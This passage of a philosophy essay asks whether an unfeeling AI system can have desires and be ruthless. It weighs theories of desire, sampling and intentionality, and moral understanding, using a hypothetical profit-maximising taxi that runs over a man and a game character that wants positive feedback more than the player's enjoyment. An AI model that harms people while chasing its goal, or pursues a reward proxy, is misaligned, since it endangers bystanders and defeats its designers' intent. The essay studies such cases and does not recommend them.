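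Altehenger and colleagues describe a computer-game character that is designed to maximise a human player's enjoyment and learns from the player's feedback. They conclude that it has an intrinsic desire for positive feedback. That differs from a desire for the player's enjoyment, because people can give positive feedback on things they didn't enjoy. Similarly, a taxi that learns from an entry in its accounts might want a larger entry rather than the money it is supposed to want.

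The theory also requires the system itself to represent what it desires. In many training arrangements, a separate program calculates the reward and uses it to adjust the neural network, which never receives the reward as an input. The reward system is therefore at least partly outside the network that is supposed to have the desire. This is less of a problem for Tesber, because Altehenger and colleagues stipulate that it represents that it has maximised profit and that this representation generates the reward signal, though a real taxi might not work that way.

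#### When the learning stops

Developers usually fix a language model's weights, the numerical settings that determine how it responds, before they release it. Ordinary use does not change the weights and involves no reward signal that could. If desire requires a working reward system, the released model desires nothing and only retains the results of past learning. Its behaviour would be closer to habit, which Arpaly and Schroeder distinguish from desire when they explain why addicts are not as bad as they look.

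The same applies to Tesber after its owners lock its software at noon. If the lock shuts down the reward system, the reward theory implies that Tesber wants profit in the morning and nothing in the afternoon. The argument would then show only that Tesber was ruthless before noon.

This is hard to believe. If a drug prevented any lasting change to the connections in your brain for an hour, you would learn nothing from your lunch, but you would surely still want it. A defender of the reward theory can agree, because the drug blocks the effects of the learning signal and not the signal itself. By the same reasoning, Tesber still has the right sort of system if its software computes δ at every step and the lock merely discards the result. But if the engineers removed that component to save computing power, Tesber no longer has the right sort of system, and released language models normally don't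 either. It would be surprising if that engineering choice determined whether a machine wanted anything.

A defender could answer that theories of what things really are often surprise people, and that odd cases about taxis should count for little against a theory based on how brains work. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as an account of human desire, but a less convincing reason to deny desires to everything built differently.

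A better test for the locked taxi is what it does when the theatre closes. A taxi that has only stored estimates will keep driving there and waiting for fares. One that can still work out from current information where the fares are will go elsewhere, without any change to its weights. The second taxi still seems to want profit, but it is much more doubtful that the first does. This test concerns how the taxi is disposed to act and does not rely on the reward theory. Altehenger and colleagues would therefore do better to rely on dispositions or functions when they discuss systems that have stopped learning. This would require fairly little change to their argument, because the principle about blame refers to intrinsic desires, not to reward.

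Perhaps a model can learn without changing its weights. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems have even the basic agency of a bacterium, partly on the grounds that models such as ChatGPT cannot learn from experience in real time. The claim about learning is too strong as it stands. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe experiments in which a model does a task well after seeing a few examples of it in its prompt. Researchers have identified internal states, called function vectors, that seem to represent the task and cause the model to carry it out.

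However, learning from examples does not by itself amount to learning from reward. For the reward theory to apply, something inside the model would have to act as a positive learning signal when the model represented, say, a satisfied user, and strengthen the behaviour that led to that representation for the rest of the conversation. That is possible, but a model's success at copying a pattern is not evidence that it happens.

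### Desire as a disposition to feel

On the phenomenological view, to desire something is to be disposed to have certain feelings about it, such as pleasure on coming to believe that it has happened. A taxi that feels nothing would then want nothing. Altehenger and colleagues reply that nobody knows which physical or functional properties feelings depend on, so we cannot rule out that machines have them. That is true, but it supports their argument much less than the other theories of desire did. The argument requires that Tesber wants profit, and the reply only gives us a reason to suspend judgment about whether it does. If desires require feelings, we need a theory of consciousness before we can tell whether the argument succeeds.

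### Desire as whatever best predicts behaviour

Interpretationists think that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that makes sense in light of them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "the intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. *AI Wellbeing* quotes his claim that whatever this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Altehenger and colleagues discuss Dennett only in a footnote, because they think it fairly obvious that many AI systems have desires on his view. Tesber certainly does, because if you knew only what it could detect and that it wanted profit, you could predict that it would keep to the speed limit in front of a police car and ignore the limit in an empty lane.

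The usual objection is that, on this view, even a thermostat might "want" the room to be at 20 degrees. But ascribing a desire to a simple thermostat tells you nothing beyond the fact that it turns the heating on when the temperature falls. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) makes a similar distinction between people, whose behaviour is well explained by beliefs and desires, and apples, whose behaviour isn't. It groups language models with people. Its main evidence is that models can use new names to refer to new things, which is easier to explain by what a model believes and intends than by the details of how it works. Someone could still explain this behaviour by those details, but the same is true of people's behaviour.

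Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, is more cautious and credits language models with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that Chalmers defines quasi-belief exactly as interpretationists define belief, but as a stipulation rather than a theory of what beliefs are. Congdon suggests that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, quasi-desires to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists. This vocabulary is useful for predicting Claude, but it doesn't help show that Tesber is blameworthy, because the sceptic's original reply was that Tesber is only figuratively indifferent, and she could readily agree that it is quasi-ruthless.

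Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who have written on what ChatGPT wants, reject the idea that such desires are second-rate. In a comment on a post by pauldfr, Goldstein compares them with tectonic plates. He holds that the plates exist if and only if geologists' best theory includes them, which depends on whether they help to explain the data. If the data of psychology are behaviour, then a machine has desires if and only if the best theory of its behaviour includes them. Nobody calls tectonic plates "as if" objects, and Goldstein sees no reason to treat desires differently. He and Lederman call this view objective interpretationism. On this view, a machine can have desires without structured internal representations. The desires belong to the agent in a particular conversation, so the "same" model can want different things in different conversations.

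In reply, pauldfr points out that we infer the existence of tectonic plates because they cause what we observe. This is a good point, especially for blame, because Arpaly and Schroeder's principle requires a desire, or the lack of one, to explain what the agent did. If "it wants profit" merely summarises the taxi's driving, it doesn't explain why the taxi runs the man over, since running him over is part of the driving it summarises. Goldstein can answer that a good explanation of behaviour need not pick out a separate part of the machine, just as "the market panicked" can explain a crash although no component of the market is the panic. This disagreement matters little for Tesber, because the story describes its goal and its inferences as part of how it works, but what is inside language models is an open question.

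Dennett himself may have come to require more than successful prediction. According to *Desire homuncularism*, a talk that develops his late work, he suggested in 2017 that genuine minds need an architecture built from parts that have simpler forms of caring and agency of their own. Living cells plausibly qualify, since each has to keep itself going, but the components of a taxi don't seem to. If this is right, predicting Tesber well is not enough to show that it wants anything, and the theory that seemed easiest of the five for machines to satisfy is one of the hardest.

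### Looking for desires in language models

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for desires in both a language model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. According to Friedman and Duede, Goldstein and Levinstein think the internal search is unusually promising, because researchers have limited behavioural evidence about models but perfect access to their internals. The standard tool is a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts some property of the input from the model's internal activity alone. If a probe can tell true sentences from false ones, for example, the model presumably represents truth or something close to it.

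Friedman and Duede doubt that a probe can settle what attitude a model has. In their main example, a barrister accepts for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, without believing it. A probe would probably find the same thing whether she believed it or only accepted it, since both states guide what she says. But a belief stays the same across contexts and responds to evidence, while acceptance changes with what is at stake. The same problem arises for desires. The agent with the Valentine's Day party has some state that represents the party and guides its planning. A probe might well find that state, but even a perfect picture of it in one context wouldn't show whether the agent wanted the party or was only doing its job.

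They also discuss a looser standard, which *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025) uses to argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. By this standard, something has desires if it has enough of the features typical of desire. These include acting to bring about the desired thing, taking pleasure in it, believing that it is good, attending to reasons for it and noticing information that bears on it. Tesber clearly acts to bring things about and notices relevant information. A language model might have several of the features, depending on how much one reads into its output. But nobody has said how many are enough, and people who think pleasure matters most will not accept that the other features can make up for its absence.

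Behaviour can at least show whether it is useful to describe a machine as having mental states. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests this for beliefs. It treats a belief as a hidden state that each answer reflects with some noise, estimates that state from a model's responses to several prompts about the same case, and checks how well the estimate reconstructs the model's statements and decisions. For the most capable models, a single hidden state reconstructed behaviour across 16 different prompts with a score above 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probabilities that models stated in words were also fairly good measures of the hidden state.

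This is encouraging for interpretationists, though the decision problems were a narrow sample of what people use models for, and a model could have coherent beliefs without wanting anything. A similar test for desires would offer a model many pairs of outcomes in different wordings and check whether one ranking predicted its choices. If its choices changed whenever the two outcomes swapped places, there would be no reason to attribute the ranking to the model. Even a stable ranking could reflect what the model had learned about what people say they prefer. The ranking would be much better evidence of desires if it also predicted what the model did as an agent when nobody had asked about its preferences.

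### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models can be responsible for anything, however they behave. His argument concerns models built on the transformer, the type of neural network behind most of them:

1. Moral responsibility requires agency that can bear commitments.
2. Such agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take one's actions as one's own.
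3. Such agency is the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor this capacity, so they lack free will of this kind.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Intentionality is the property of being about something. It is intrinsic if a state has its meaning for the subject who is in it, and derived if the meaning comes from someone else's interpretation. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't one is mistaken, but a thermometer that reads 22 degrees in a freezing room is just broken, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it.

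Keshet supports the fourth premise partly by describing how models produce text. At each step the network computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampling procedure picks one, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Keshet says this variability is random selection from a learned distribution, and that the system does not deliberate or commit itself to anything.

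He is right that randomness is not authorship, but a process with a random step may still have an author. Users can also turn the randomness off by choosing greedy decoding, which Keshet mentions and which always picks the most probable token. A model presumably doesn't gain or lose agency when somebody changes this setting, so the sampling can't rule agency out. If a model weighs anything, it does so earlier, in the computation that makes one continuation more probable than another. Suppose Tesber chose its routes by lottery but gave the most profitable routes the most tickets. Tesber's desire for profit would still explain why the lottery usually picked a lucrative route.

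Keshet's argument therefore depends on the claim that the earlier computation is only a matter of statistical patterns. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, observes that neural mechanisms of some sort produce our own utterances too. Keshet does not deny this, and he allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis. But then he needs to say what brains have that these networks lack, and calling the computation "statistical" describes the mechanism without identifying that difference.

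He also wrongly says that developers do not use sampling during training. That is true of the first stage, in which a model predicts the next token of existing text and always sees the real preceding words, but not of the reinforcement learning that commonly follows. In that later stage, the model samples its own answers, a person or program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This does not show that the model has desires. But a system that has learned from the results of its own outputs is more than a record of how other people write, and on the reward theory that difference could matter.

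Keshet's argument from grounding is better. If a model has learned only from text, its tokens are related only to other tokens, so it is unclear how they could be about dogs except to us. He extends this to models that process images, because text tends to dominate in them and they often describe things that aren't there. But a model that describes a dog in a photograph of an empty yard seems to have got something wrong about the yard. Keshet could reply that it has merely malfunctioned, like the thermometer, but that would assume what he set out to show, that its states have no meaning for it. The argument also barely applies to Tesber, which has sensors, moves through the streets and need not generate text.

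His replies to the rival theories are brief. He says that Dennett's stance is useful for prediction but does not establish that anything has intentionality. Interpretationists would deny the second claim. Against functionalists, he says that equivalence in inputs and outputs is not enough. Most functionalists agree, since they care about the causal roles of states inside the system.

His point about commitments is more plausible. He notes that a model may say in one context that people ought to keep their promises and later produce a justification for breaking them, without treating either statement as binding. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on sampling. He argues that making a commitment means occupying a position in a social practice where others can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw your standing. Language models do not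 occupy this position, however capable they are, although Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give them one.

But an animal can want something without holding a position in a social practice. A cat that scratches at the door wants to go out, though it has made no commitments. If models cannot make commitments either, it may be a mistake to demand that they keep their word or answer for breaking it, but they could still want things and be indifferent to the people in their way. Only the claim about intentionality threatens that possibility, because a desire has to be for something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, also deny that models have the intentions they would need for their words to mean anything. If they are right, a model's statement that it wants to help is no evidence that it wants to. We would have to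 judge what it wants from what it does, as we do with the cat.

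## Whether having a moral character requires being able to feel

The cat at the door presumably feels something when nobody lets it out. Most people assume that Tesber feels nothing, and many would say that this is why it can't really be ruthless, whatever it wants. But the assumption supports that conclusion only together with some further claim about what requires feeling. There are at least four candidates:

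- Agency requires feeling. Things happen in a machine that feels nothing, but it never acts.
- Moral understanding requires feeling. Something that has never been in pain can't grasp why it is bad to hurt people.
- Blame requires a target that feels. There is no point in blaming something that can't feel bad about what it did.
- Caring requires feeling. Something that feels nothing cares about nothing.

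One could accept some of these claims and reject others, though writers on machine responsibility often treat them as one. A cat, for example, can feel and act without any moral understanding. Some of the claims also matter more to attributability than others. Without agency or cares, Tesber would have no will for its conduct to express. It might still have a will if it understood morality badly, or if nobody could hurt it by blaming it.

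### Acting without feeling

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that computer scientists and philosophers could build a robot that is a moral agent if they could give it any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. For her, a moral agent can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does, so her claim goes beyond attributability. She argues that the robot could act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding.

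Action is the easiest part of moral character to explain without feeling. On the standard theory, you act intentionally if your beliefs, desires and intentions cause what you do in the right way, and these states often don't feel like anything. Someone who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but she doesn't feel anything in believing it. Someone who wants a marker to write on a whiteboard need not feel any longing for it.

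These people are conscious, though, so the examples don't quite establish what Semler needs. They show that a being that feels can have beliefs it doesn't feel, but not that a being that never feels anything can have beliefs. Perhaps the traveller's belief counts as one partly because she could call it to mind. The main theories of belief are better evidence, because they define belief by internal representations, patterns of behaviour or causal roles, without reference to feeling. The main theories of desire also leave out feeling, except for the one that defines desires as dispositions to have feelings. Unless that theory is right, there seems little reason to think that agency requires feeling.

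In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) is much less willing to credit machines with morally relevant agency. If a robot sees you struggling with your shopping and offers to carry it, she thinks your struggle works as an instruction to the robot, not as a reason to help. Algorithms also cannot question their purpose. A killer robot can't become a pacifist after reflecting on its victims, and an algorithm that helps to sell nearly worthless degrees to poor people can't quit for more ethical work. Véliz accepts that genes and culture program people too. But someone with a religious education might feel dissatisfied and change the course of her life, while an algorithm has no feelings that could prompt it to change.

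This may show that algorithms lack autonomy in a demanding sense, but it doesn't show that they lack the agency that attributability requires, because many ruthless people never question what they are for either.

Semler's conclusion is about what is possible, but she argues in *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025) that existing language models and reinforcement-learning systems have no mental states and therefore do not act intentionally. If she is right, those systems are not agents of the relevant kind, for reasons unrelated to feeling.

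### Understanding what pain is

Philosophers of mind use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. Véliz adapts the idea to ethics. A moral zombie would give to charity, protect the vulnerable, insult people and betray friends just as we do, but it would never feel pain, pleasure, empathy or guilt. She thinks algorithms already resemble moral zombies in some of their tasks, such as deciding who gets a job, though no algorithm can develop a passion for a kind of film.

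Véliz's main claim is that a moral zombie could not be a moral agent, because understanding what it means to inflict pain takes experience of pain. If you ask a moral zombie to stop stepping on your foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves, Véliz doubts that it has responded to your reason, since it has never felt pain. She does not require experience of every kind of pain, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour by extrapolating from pains of their own. But a being that feels nothing cannot do this. Its "values" would be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights.

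Semler replies that having a concept means being able to use it correctly and in sophisticated ways. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary, and someone with moral concepts should be able to tell a moral rule from a mere convention. On this view, you can have the concept of sandpaper without ever having touched any. Pain is harder, because part of our concept of it comes from feeling it ourselves. But we also have a third-person concept of pain, which we use when someone else is in pain. A robot with only this concept could still know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain changes how they act and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

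The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno sets a higher standard. He compares an agent without moral emotions to a blind person who has a device that identifies the frequency of light. She could make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make, but she could not grasp why certain colours make people calm or tired, since that depends on how the colours look. Semler answers that the blind person still has the concept of red, and that she can learn that blue is calming and even what neural mechanism makes it so.

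Responding to moral reasons involves noticing what matters morally, treating it as a reason and adjusting what one does. Semler imagines a man, Aleks, whose quickest way home would injure a bystander. Aleks has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against that route, and be able to take the longer one for that reason. Véliz thinks he must also feel the pull of the reason. Semler accepts that feelings usually help people make such decisions, but they also mislead us, and we sometimes do the right thing by ignoring them. If we discovered that someone had long made sensitive moral decisions without feelings playing any part, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons.

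Moral understanding requires more than following good rules. Semler describes it with a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, such as following an explanation of why something is wrong, explaining it in your own words and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. None of these abilities obviously involves feeling. Semler also doubts that experience is what enables people to understand one another. Being sad now and then does not teach you what depression is like, and a depressed friend could fairly object if you said it did. People who have never been refugees can understand why it matters that someone is a refugee. We think it is wrong to make octopuses suffer, although we can't imagine what their suffering is like.

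But everyone in these examples has felt something, which is all Véliz requires. Semler admits that we know of nothing that has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. She tries to shift the burden of proof by imagining a zombie that has injured someone. It can explain why it did so and why that was wrong, and it offers the victim compensation. It lacks only a sense of what the injury feels like, and Semler does not see why that should stop us from holding it responsible.

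Véliz could reply that Hills's abilities concern knowing why something is so, and that pain is bad largely because of how it feels. A zombie that doesn't know how pain feels therefore seems not to know fully why it is bad. It can know that the badness lies in the feeling, but only second-hand, as you can know that a joke is funny because of a pun in a language you don't speak. Semler's case is stronger for wrongs that have little to do with pain, such as rigging an election, because it is unclear what having felt pain would add to an understanding of why they are wrong.

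#### Whether attributability needs this understanding

An agent can be indifferent to something it understands poorly. Arpaly and Schroeder's principle doesn't require an agent to understand why a good desire is good. Even if an agent must be able to represent what it fails to care about, Tesber only has to represent the man and his death. It doesn't need to know what being run over feels like, and Travis probably didn't think about that either.

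Véliz holds that algorithms can act from neither good will nor ill will because they are not sentient. But the earlier book by Arpaly that she quotes in support also describes a deficiency in good will, which includes "obliviousness or indifference to morally relevant factors". The argument about Tesber relies on this deficiency, and Véliz does not say why a machine couldn't have it. She does quote Arpaly's remark that we can't blame a creature that can't be expected to perceive what matters morally, just as an elephant can't be expected to perceive legal factors. If the man's death matters because of everything he would have enjoyed, perhaps Tesber can't be expected to perceive why it matters. This is Véliz's best reply, but it makes blame depend on more understanding than we require of people. A burglar who has never thought about why property matters is still a thief, and hardly anybody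 could give a good account of why death is bad.

Véliz's argument counts more strongly against kind machines than against ruthless ones. If the healthcare robot that Altehenger and colleagues imagine can't grasp what suffering is, it may lack the concept it needs for a good desire and want only that patients stop groaning. In a similar example from Véliz, a programmer who wants an algorithm not to make people suffer might tell it not to make them cry, and it would then be unable to recognize that vaccinating a tearful child is right. So if experience is necessary for moral understanding, machines might be capable of ruthlessness but not of kindness. That result is odd, but no odder than the principle that indifference is enough for blame while praise requires more.

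### Shame and the point of blaming

In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Himma takes moral agency to be accountability for one's behaviour. He thinks it requires the ability to choose freely and to tell right from wrong, and that both probably require consciousness. He adds that it is rational to praise, reward, censure or punish only beings that can experience states like pride and shame.

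Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, helps to explain why someone might think that moral character requires feeling. Suppose you blame a woman for something she did. She agrees that you have good reason to be angry and promises to act better in future, but she feels neither guilt nor shame. You would probably wonder whether there was any point in blaming her, when you could just have told her why her action was unacceptable. If she had done something evil, you would still want her to feel worse. Bernáth concludes that the purpose of blame is to cause painful moral emotions. A machine that can't suffer is immune to blame, as it is to punishment.

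Madva (2019) reaches a similar conclusion by considering what a responsible agent must be like. He suggests that, on views inspired by Strawson, such an agent must be capable of the reactive attitudes, the family of emotions that includes resentment, and that these are partly a matter of feeling. He is arguing against the view that responsibility requires only "access" consciousness, in which information is available to the rest of the mind for purposes such as reasoning. A zombie would have access consciousness. Madva objects that saying this is enough for responsibility begs the question against Strawson's followers.

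These arguments are fairly persuasive about accountability. Bernáth defines blame as a hostile attitude and says the blamer at least prefers that the target feel remorse. He distinguishes this from merely evaluating an action or a trait. Attributability blame is not hostile and doesn't require wanting anyone to feel bad.

It would be strange if judging someone's character correctly required that person to be capable of shame. Suppose the diary of a slave trader who died two hundred years ago shows that he was callous. Bernáth handles the case of the dead by pointing out that somebody could have punished them in a blame-related way while they were alive. But if the trader had been incapable of shame all his life, blaming him to his face would have achieved nothing, and you would hardly think him less callous for that. Himma's condition could make it pointless to censure the trader, but he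 would still have been callous. It is a separate question whether disapproval, unlike evaluation, is fitting only if it can reach its target.

#### The Extension Argument

Some philosophers accept that machines lack consciousness and still hold that they could be responsible in the full sense. Bernáth reconstructs their reasoning as what he calls the Extension Argument, which he finds in the work of the legal theorist Jaap Hage and across several of Dennett's books and papers:

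1. Highly developed machines without consciousness do not differ from human beings in any metaphysical respect that is relevant to moral responsibility.
2. If there is no such difference, then whether we should hold either machines or humans responsible depends on the overall value of the results.
3. It could turn out that holding such machines responsible has good results overall.
4. If holding a kind of being responsible has good results overall, then beings of that kind are responsible.
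5. So it could turn out that machines without consciousness are morally responsible.

Hage supports the first premise by arguing that physical events have only physical causes, so consciousness as such makes no difference to what anyone does. The later premises come from a familiar defence of holding people responsible, which is that people behave better when they know they will be held responsible. Hage thinks a sufficiently flexible program could also take its potential responsibility into account when deciding what to do.

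Bernáth objects that the argument's premises do not fit together. Its defenders use science to dismiss a widely shared moral conviction, that consciousness matters to responsibility, but then rely on more contested moral convictions about consequences. If they reply that we should trust moral convictions except where science refutes them, they need very strong evidence that consciousness has no effects, and philosophers still dispute whether it has any. Also, if the success of physical explanation is a reason to deny that experiences cause anything, it seems an equally good reason to deny that they exist. Without pleasure and suffering, it is hard to see what would make consequences good or bad.

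He also doubts that anyone could work out the long-run effects of blaming machines, when philosophers can't even agree whether blaming people does any good. He adds that the fourth premise seems to confuse being responsible with being useful to hold responsible. When we ask whether someone was responsible for an accident, we look at what happened before and during it, not at what will happen if we blame him.

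This last point probably defeats the argument. But the case against Tesber is a different argument, because it doesn't depend on whether blaming Tesber would do any good, or on the claim that consciousness has no effects. Semler doesn't rely on either idea, and Bernáth says that arguments for less robust kinds of responsibility need separate examination. He has another general worry, that a caring robot might follow the rules of good care without understanding why they are good. This is close to Véliz's point about understanding, and the same reply applies.

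### Caring as a disposition to feel

The claim about caring is a more serious threat. Shoemaker thinks attributability requires cares, which he takes to be emotional dispositions. If you care about your sister, you worry when she is ill, feel relieved when she recovers and get angry when somebody cheats her. Véliz quotes a 2003 article in which Shoemaker says that a being that could not feel would by definition be unable to care. Its options would all be on an equal footing, because it would have no emotional investment in any of them. Semler accepts that her argument will not convince people who hold theories of this kind.

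On this view, the problem is that Tesber doesn't care about profit, not that it doesn't care about the man in the lane. Travis doesn't care about the man either, but his act shows that he puts money above a man's life. If Tesber cares about nothing, it has no such priorities, and its indifference would be much like a snowstorm's, as the sceptic claimed.

But Shoemaker's remark about options does not seem true of machines. Tesber ranks its options by how much money they make and reliably takes the best one, so they are not on an equal footing. Perhaps people need emotions to see some options as better than others, but that would be a fact about how people work.

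It is also doubtful that caring consists of emotions rather than being expressed in them. A mother whose medication has left her emotionally numb for months might still get up every night to feed the baby, notice a rash that everyone else has missed and give up a job she wanted because the hours would keep her away. It would be harsh to say that she has stopped caring about the baby. Shoemaker could reply that she still has the disposition to feel the emotions and the drug only blocks its effects. But if the drug removed the disposition and the rest of her behaviour stayed the same, it still seems false that she wouldn't care about her child, though she would have lost something and might well say so. Arpaly and Schroeder can say that caring is wanting the child to be well for its own sake, and that she still wants this.

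Even if caring consists of emotional dispositions, it requires consciousness only if emotions must be felt. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that a company can have something that plays the role of guilt. As Semler reports their view, the company can believe that it is responsible, focus on its own failures, make amends and change whatever led to the offence. It can do all this without feeling anything. A machine could similarly have a state that played much of the role of worry. It would keep returning to a threat, look for ways to remove it and interrupt other tasks until the threat had passed. Many people will say that this isn't worry unless it feels like something. They may be right about the word, but they still need a reason to think that an agent must have the feeling, and not just a state with this role, for its acts to show what it cares about.

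The emotional account gives the best available reason to think that attributability requires feeling, but the reason is not conclusive. Its defenders have to show that caring consists of emotions and that emotions have to be felt. For now, the desire-based account seems to me to explain the numb mother better, but people who share Shoemaker's view of caring have a principled reason to exclude Tesber.

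### Psychopaths

People with psychopathy seem to lack guilt, remorse and sympathy for their victims. If Watson, Talbert and Shoemaker are right that such people can still be responsible in the attributability sense, an agent doesn't need moral emotions for its conduct to show that it is ruthless.

Some philosophers deny that psychopaths are responsible. Véliz cites Neil Levy, who argues that psychopaths are not full moral agents because they can't appreciate moral reasons as moral reasons and are not to blame for how they are. She also cites Michael McKenna, who thinks sociopaths are incapable of moral understanding and so are not morally responsible. But McKenna understands responsible agency as accountability for guiding one's conduct by the demands of morality. One can deny that psychopaths are accountable in this sense and still think some of them are ruthless.

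The science doesn't settle the matter either. Semler notes that psychopaths might understand morality perfectly well but lack the motivation to act on it, in which case they are moral agents, but bad ones. If they are not moral agents, that might be because they have problems with rational self-control, not because they lack shared feeling.

The comparison with Tesber fails in one important way, because psychopaths do feel. They enjoy things and can be hurt. At most, their case shows that an agent can be ruthless without moral emotions, not that it can be ruthless without any feelings at all. Véliz makes this point to defend her own view. She claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency, and allows that moral emotions might be necessary too. She also cites research on psychopathy and pain by Brislin and colleagues (2016), which suggests that people who tolerate pain better tend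 to be more callous. Perhaps being less sensitive to one's own pain makes one less sensitive to other people's.

A lack of feeling may well be what makes some people callous, but that is no reason to deny that they are callous. If it were, we would have less to say against a man who felt little for his victims than against one who felt more.

One could extend the comparison by removing the rest of a psychopath's feelings one at a time, but I don't think this argument works as it stands. He might lose his enjoyment of music, then the taste of his coffee, then the ache in his back. None of these had anything to do with his ruthlessness, so it seems that he should be just as ruthless at the end, when he feels nothing. But the same reasoning would make a single grain of sand a heap, because removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. The example still gives Véliz some reason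 to explain what the last few feelings were contributing.

### Companies

Companies are a better match for Tesber in one respect, since hardly anybody thinks a company itself feels anything. Still, people call companies greedy, and they don't always mean the managers. Semler describes an oil spill for which no individual is clearly responsible, because it resulted from the company's structure and operations. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that companies can be genuine agents. If so, Semler thinks, it is not hard to see how they could have moral obligations and be responsible for breaking them. If such a company cut its safety checks every year because they reduced profits, "greedy" would seem a fair description of the company, even if every engineer there had argued for more checks.

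But companies have members who feel. Semler acknowledges that a defender of the consciousness requirement could use this to explain why companies can be agents, and Bernáth finds it intuitively plausible that a group can be responsible only if its members are conscious. Companies are therefore not examples of character without any feeling. A company would be such an example if software replaced its members one by one while its targets and procedures stayed the same. But that company would be another AI system, and anyone who doubts that Tesber is ruthless will also doubt that the company is still greedy.

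A company can be greedy even if all its employees are embarrassed by its prices and go along with them to keep their jobs, so its greed doesn't come from their feelings. Their feelings might still give the company understanding, since somebody in it knows what it is like to be hurt. This would bring us back to Véliz's argument.

We can combine the two comparisons by imagining a company made up entirely of psychopaths. Nobody in it feels guilt or sympathy, and the company itself feels nothing. Most people would call it ruthless without hesitation. Its members do have some feelings, since they enjoy their bonuses and dislike toothache. Someone who thinks that the company is ruthless but that Tesber can't be has to explain why these feelings make the difference, when they belong to the members and have nothing to do with morality. She could say that a company needs members who can feel in order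 to be an agent, but that is the claim about agency, the least plausible of the four. Or she could say that even a psychopath knows what pain is. I find that reply more attractive, but it supports at most a requirement that somebody involved understand pain, and Tesber's designers presumably do.

### What would still set such agents apart

In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) rejects Indifference, the principle that if engineers built moral agents that feel nothing, we would have no reason to prefer a conscious agent to one of these for any moral decision. She argues that some roles require more than moral agency. She does not think that humans would make better moral decisions, and she denies that she is favouring her own species.

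Semler describes two asymmetries between human and artificial agents. Humans have moral status, so we can wrong them, while artificial agents without consciousness lack it. Humans also feel emotions, while artificial agents have at most something that functions like emotion. The first claim depends on the controversial view that only conscious beings have moral status, which Semler assumes but does not defend in her thesis.

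The asymmetries matter more in some jobs than in others. Semler thinks that a mechanic deciding whether to move you up the queue because your cat is ill could just as well be artificial, as long as it weighs your claim properly. But Semler thinks a military commander who sends a soldier on a dangerous operation should be human, because the two need to trust each other and we expect the commander to feel the weight of the decision and live with it afterwards. Semler would also keep artificial agents off juries, because a juror should be the defendant's peer, and part of being a peer is that the two could be in each other's positions.

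Holding these agents responsible would also be different. After the oil spill, we can fine the company and make it review its safety procedures, but we can't make it feel terrible about the seabirds, and Semler thinks this is part of what people want when they blame someone. An artificial agent would leave them unsatisfied in the same way. But Semler concludes that if it has no moral status, we may punish it in whatever way gets the best results, even by destroying it or punishing it for something it didn't do.

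None of this affects whether the agent is ruthless. Semler distinguishes being responsible from holding responsible, and her asymmetries limit only how we can appropriately respond. If she is right about moral status, calling a careful taxi ruthless would still be false, even though it wouldn't wrong the taxi the way it would wrong a careful driver.

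## What ruthless, selfish and unjust each mean

The words "ruthless", "selfish" and "unjust" each have their own conditions, and a machine could meet the conditions for one but not the others, though people often use the words together when they complain about machines. Altehenger and colleagues call Travis both ruthless and selfish for what he does in the lane. They argue that Tesber is blameworthy too, but it doesn't follow that Tesber is both ruthless and selfish. For one thing, Travis keeps the money, while a taxi's takings normally go to its owner.

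Philosophers call words like "ruthless", "selfish" and "unjust" thick terms, because they both describe and evaluate. Vayrynen (2016), in *Thick Ethical Concepts*, contrasts them with thin terms such as "good" and "wrong", which evaluate but hardly describe. If someone calls your new neighbour a bad man, you know to be careful but not what to expect. If they call him selfish, you can guess that he won't lend you his ladder.

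Philosophers disagree about whether the evaluation is part of what "selfish" means or only something that speakers usually convey when they use the word. The second view suggests a compromise about machines. People call a chess program ruthless, often admiringly, and mean only that it never eases up on a losing opponent. Perhaps Tesber also fits the description without the criticism applying.

But there must be a reason why the criticism is absent. In chess, the reason is that the opponent agreed to play and loses only a game. That reason doesn't apply to the man in the lane, who agreed to nothing and loses his life. Someone who accepts the description of Tesber but rejects the criticism needs another reason, such as that Tesber has no will.

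### Ruthless, and how it differs from cruel

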